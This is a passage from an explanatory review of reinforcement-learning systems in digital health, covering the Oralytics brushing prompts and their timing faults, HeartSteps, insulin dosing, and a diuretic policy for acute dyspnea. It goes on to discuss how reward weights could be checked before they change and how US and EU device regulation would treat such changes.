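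Trella and colleagues simulated 100 trials for each combination of penalties. Setting both penalties to zero gave the worst brushing in every version of the simulator, both on average and for the participant at the 25th percentile. The best penalties were higher when people tired of prompts more severely. For the participant at the 25th percentile, the extra penalty for good brushers was best set at zero, since people who brush badly rarely trigger it. The team planned to set both penalties to 100 as a compromise.

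The simulation is limited evidence that some penalty for prompts is better than none, because the simulated people tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds where the penalty began. The simulator's design therefore favoured this kind of penalty. It doesn't test whether real people tire of prompts at 50% or 80%, or at all within 70 days.

### What the first trial showed

The 2024 paper analyses 72 of the 79 participants, because an engineering fault spoiled the data from the rest. To check whether the program had learned anything, Trella and colleagues reran the trial 500 times in a simulator where prompts had no effect in a given situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The program had apparently learned that prompts are useful in the evening for people who have brushed badly, received few prompts and not opened the app, and that it should not prompt people in the morning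 when they were already brushing for about 100 seconds and opening the app. A third apparent lesson could easily have been due to chance.

These lessons concern the reward, which includes a penalty for prompts, so a prompt may have improved brushing a little even when the program calculated that it was not worth sending. The paper leaves the trial's planned primary analysis, which would test whether prompts improved brushing overall, to later work.

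The most serious fault found so far was in the timing of prompts. Participants gave their usual brushing times before the trial, and the system scheduled prompts by those times throughout. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed. Participants brushed before the prompt in 47.6% of these half-days, and an average of 2.2 hours after it in the rest.

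A prompt sent after a participant has brushed can't improve that session, but the program would presumably still have counted the session as the prompt's result. Late prompts would therefore have made prompts in general look less useful than they are. The participants' answers about their routines went out of date even though they were at most ten weeks old. If a system asked patients for their outcome weights only once, those answers could go out of date in the same way, and no sensor would detect the change.

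The trial data also provide little evidence about whether the costs were right. Prompts were sent in 34.3% of half-days, and this share varied little between participants, so hardly anyone can have passed the 80% threshold.

### Corrections during and after the trial

Staff did step in during the trial when the software failed. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of Oralytics and MiWaves, a similar system for reducing cannabis use. The most urgent checks were for participants with far too many or too few prompts and for probabilities outside the permitted range. Neither problem was found in either trial, but less serious faults did occur. The Oralytics program crashed twice, and the app used a backup schedule already stored on participants' phones. In MiWaves, a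 mix-up over who was still enrolled gave one participant the decision meant for another, and the developers fixed it within a day.

These checks only test whether a program is working as designed, so they can't show that the design no longer suits the participants. If someone had begun to find two prompts a week irritating, no alert would have gone off. A program could also ask participants every few weeks whether the messages are still worth the interruption. This would take little effort, but neither trial reports doing it.

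According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), Oralytics stored all the raw data behind its reward because the main analysis would use brushing quality instead of the reward. This would also make the reward easier to revise later, since the designers can recalculate it for every past decision using different penalties. They could not do this with only the final number, because it combines brushing and burden.

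Gullapalli and colleagues corrected the timing with a program that updates its estimate of each person's brushing time as new data arrive. In the trial's records, prompts scheduled this way would have fallen shortly before brushing more often than prompts at the fixed times did. The correction came too late for the first trial's participants, but the team is using it in a follow-up trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* describes a 19-week trial of 230 adults, half of whom receive the digital coaching in addition to ordinary instruction. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* gives a start date of January 2026 and expects completion in September 2027. The main outcome is how often and how long people brush, so even a clear success would not show whether the program had weighed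 brushing against burden correctly.

### Walking suggestions and insulin doses

HeartSteps, an app that suggests short bouts of activity such as a walk, has gone through four versions. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports that in the first, 37 healthy, sedentary adults had a fixed 30% chance of getting a suggestion at each of five times a day. In the second, a 90-day trial, a learning algorithm determined whether to send one. The paper appeared while that trial was still running, so it describes the algorithm but not the final result.

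The participants chose the five times of day, but the researchers chose the reward, which was based on activity soon after each decision, with an allowance for the effect of a suggestion on later decisions. Trella and colleagues (2022) point out that this allowance depended only on how many suggestions a person had received, not on how active the person had been. Two people with the same number of recent suggestions would therefore have had the same allowance, even if one had walked after every suggestion and the other had ignored them all.

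The designers could revise their choices in later versions, but much else changed too. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes the participants in versions 2 and 3 as cardiac rehabilitation patients in Seattle, although the 2019 paper describes those in version 2 as people with mildly raised blood pressure. Version 4 enrolled overweight, sedentary adults in Southern California after the pandemic had begun. The 2026 paper's comparison with a larger dataset implies that each version had fewer than about 150 participants. If the best policy differed between versions, it would be hard to tell whether the new participants wanted something different or responded differently.

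*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists three things that a HeartSteps reward could include: steps, how people feel about physical activity, and use of the app. These could conflict. For example, someone who walks more because of constant reminders might come to dislike walking, but a reward based on steps would stay high until she gave up.

RL-DITR is much closer to the treatment decisions in the rest of the literature. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a model of how patients respond to insulin and used it to train a dosing policy, with rewards based on blood glucose. They tested the policy in 16 patients with type 2 diabetes. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the fall may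 have come from being in hospital under close supervision. Wang and colleagues call the results preliminary.

The patients did not set the system's goal, and they could hardly have adjusted its priorities, because the trial kept them unaware of aspects of their treatment. A reward based on glucose also has no term for the number of injections or the fear of a low reading. This may matter little over a short hospital stay, but it would matter more at home, where a patient might accept slightly higher glucose for fewer injections. EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?* reports that a later randomised trial found an AI tool for insulin dosing no worse than experienced endocrinologists, but such a comparison also tests a system under one set of goals.

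### A diuretic policy that is not yet in use

PROP-RL is a procedure for preparing a treatment policy from hospital records, and its designers tested it only on such records. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to loop diuretics, which relieve fluid in the lungs by making the body pass more salt and water. The study used records of 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital by patients who needed oxygen. The policy decides once a day whether to give a diuretic. Its only reward is +100 if the patient leaves alive or −100 if the patient dies. No patients or members of the public took part in the study's design.

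The safeguards are stricter than in most such work. The algorithm avoids treatments that clinicians rarely chose and lowers the value of options with little data. Lee and colleagues selected its settings using ten different splits of the records, and rejected any policy whose effective sample size was below 10% of the validation data. They also had the policy defer to clinicians in the 36 of 60 patient states where neither option made much difference to the outcome. Without this deferral, no candidate policy met the 10% threshold.

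In 22 of the other 24 states, the policy recommended what most clinicians already did. In the remaining two, it always recommended a diuretic, while clinicians had given one only about a third of the time. The table shows the estimates for patients admitted in 2019, whose records were not used in training.

| Patients | Estimated mortality, clinicians | Estimated mortality, policy | Reduction (95% interval) |
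|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 stays | 6.22% | 5.70% | 0.52 points (−0.03 to 1.05) |
| 2,152 stays that included either of the two states | 3.80% | 2.22% | 1.58 points (0.38 to 2.75) |

The interval for all stays barely includes zero. The statistical evidence for the larger reduction is stronger, but that reduction could still reflect hidden differences between patients who did and did not receive the drug. Rhee's stroke study shows how easily a reward based on outcomes can make such differences look like a gain.

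The two states also illustrate how a disagreement over treatment may be a disagreement over how to weight outcomes. Patients in these states had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may explain why clinicians hesitated to give diuretics. The reward does not reflect kidney damage unless the patient dies. A clinician who withholds the drug to protect the kidneys may therefore reject the policy's recommendation without disputing its estimate of the drug's effects.

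The rule for deferring has the same limitation. A state counts as unimportant if the choice of treatment hardly affects survival, even though that choice might still affect breathlessness, kidney function or length of stay. If a hospital added any of these to the reward, it would have to recalculate where the policy should defer.

Lee and colleagues regard their estimates as a preliminary step before a prospective study. They say a policy fit for use would need more data and finer treatment choices, such as exact doses and other drugs.

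### A check before the weights change

If the hospital wants to add kidney injury to the reward, several studies contain parts of a sensible check. Combining them is an inference, however, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on a ward.

1. *Estimate each outcome separately*, as Hayes and colleagues' weighted sum allows, for the current policy and for any proposed replacement. The hospital must have stored those outcomes, as Oralytics did.
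2. *Recompute the totals across the plausible range of weights.* Trella and colleagues did something similar when they tried many combinations of costs in their simulator. Taking the range from interviews with current patients is an addition.
3. *Find where the recommended treatment changes*, as Lizotte and colleagues did for schizophrenia drugs. The hospital should also estimate how uncertain these switching points are.
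4. *Check that the records contain the treatment that the new weights favour.* Lee and colleagues' minimum effective sample size is one such test, and the hospital should apply it to each group of patients whose treatment would change as well as to the whole population.
5. *Leave the decision to the clinician where the records are too thin.* This extends Lee and colleagues' rule, which defers when the choice matters little and not when the evidence is poor.

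In an invented example, a daily diuretic raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point and the chance of kidney injury by 8 points for patients in one state. If survival has weight w and avoiding kidney injury has weight 1 − w, giving and withholding the drug are equally good when w = 8(1 − w), or w = 0.89. If patients' weights on survival range from 0.8 to 0.95, the right treatment depends on the patient, and a single new weight for the whole hospital would be wrong for some of them. The right treatment also depends on the estimated survival benefit. If the true benefit is half a point, the break-even weight rises to 0.94, and nearly everyone in that range should go without the drug.

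The fourth step may give a reassuring result here, because the records could support the cautious policy better than the one that always treats. If clinicians withheld the drug on 65% of days in this state, and decided independently each day, about 12% of patients would have gone without it for all five days, while only 0.5% would have received it every day. Real decisions on successive days are not independent, so the hospital would have to count the actual patients.

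Passing the check would show only that the change is reasonable on past data. The hospital could then run the new policy for a few weeks without showing its recommendations, and ask clinicians to review the cases where it differed from the old one.

### What regulators would make of new weights

The reward in Oralytics stayed fixed because of the rules for trials. A company that sells a treatment system must instead follow the rules for medical devices, which were not written with changing preferences in mind.

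In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, lets manufacturers of AI devices seek authorisation for future changes in advance. The plan must describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

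The guidance does not discuss reward weights. A plan could presumably specify a range of weights, the tests each change must pass and the results that would rule it out, so the check above would supply much of the plan's content. Small changes within that range seem to fit well in such a plan. A move from prolonging life to providing comfort would be harder to include, because the agency might see it as a new intended use.

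Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the independent body that assessed a higher-risk device must approve any change that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. This rule probably covers new weights, because they can change which drug a patient receives.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. The technical documentation for such a system must state what it is designed to optimise for. If the system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in October 2026.

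Neither the American guidance nor the two EU laws settle whether entering new weights into a preference-conditioned policy counts as modifying the device or using it. The most natural reading is that entering new weights is ordinary use within a range the manufacturer has tested, while retraining on a new reward is a modification. The guidance and the laws also set no procedure for deciding whose weights a device should use or how often to ask patients about their priorities again.

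A hospital that changed the reward on its own would take a legal risk, because under the AI Act an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. A palliative care unit that wanted different priorities from the rest of the hospital would therefore have good reason to ask the manufacturer for an approved range of reward weights before buying the system.
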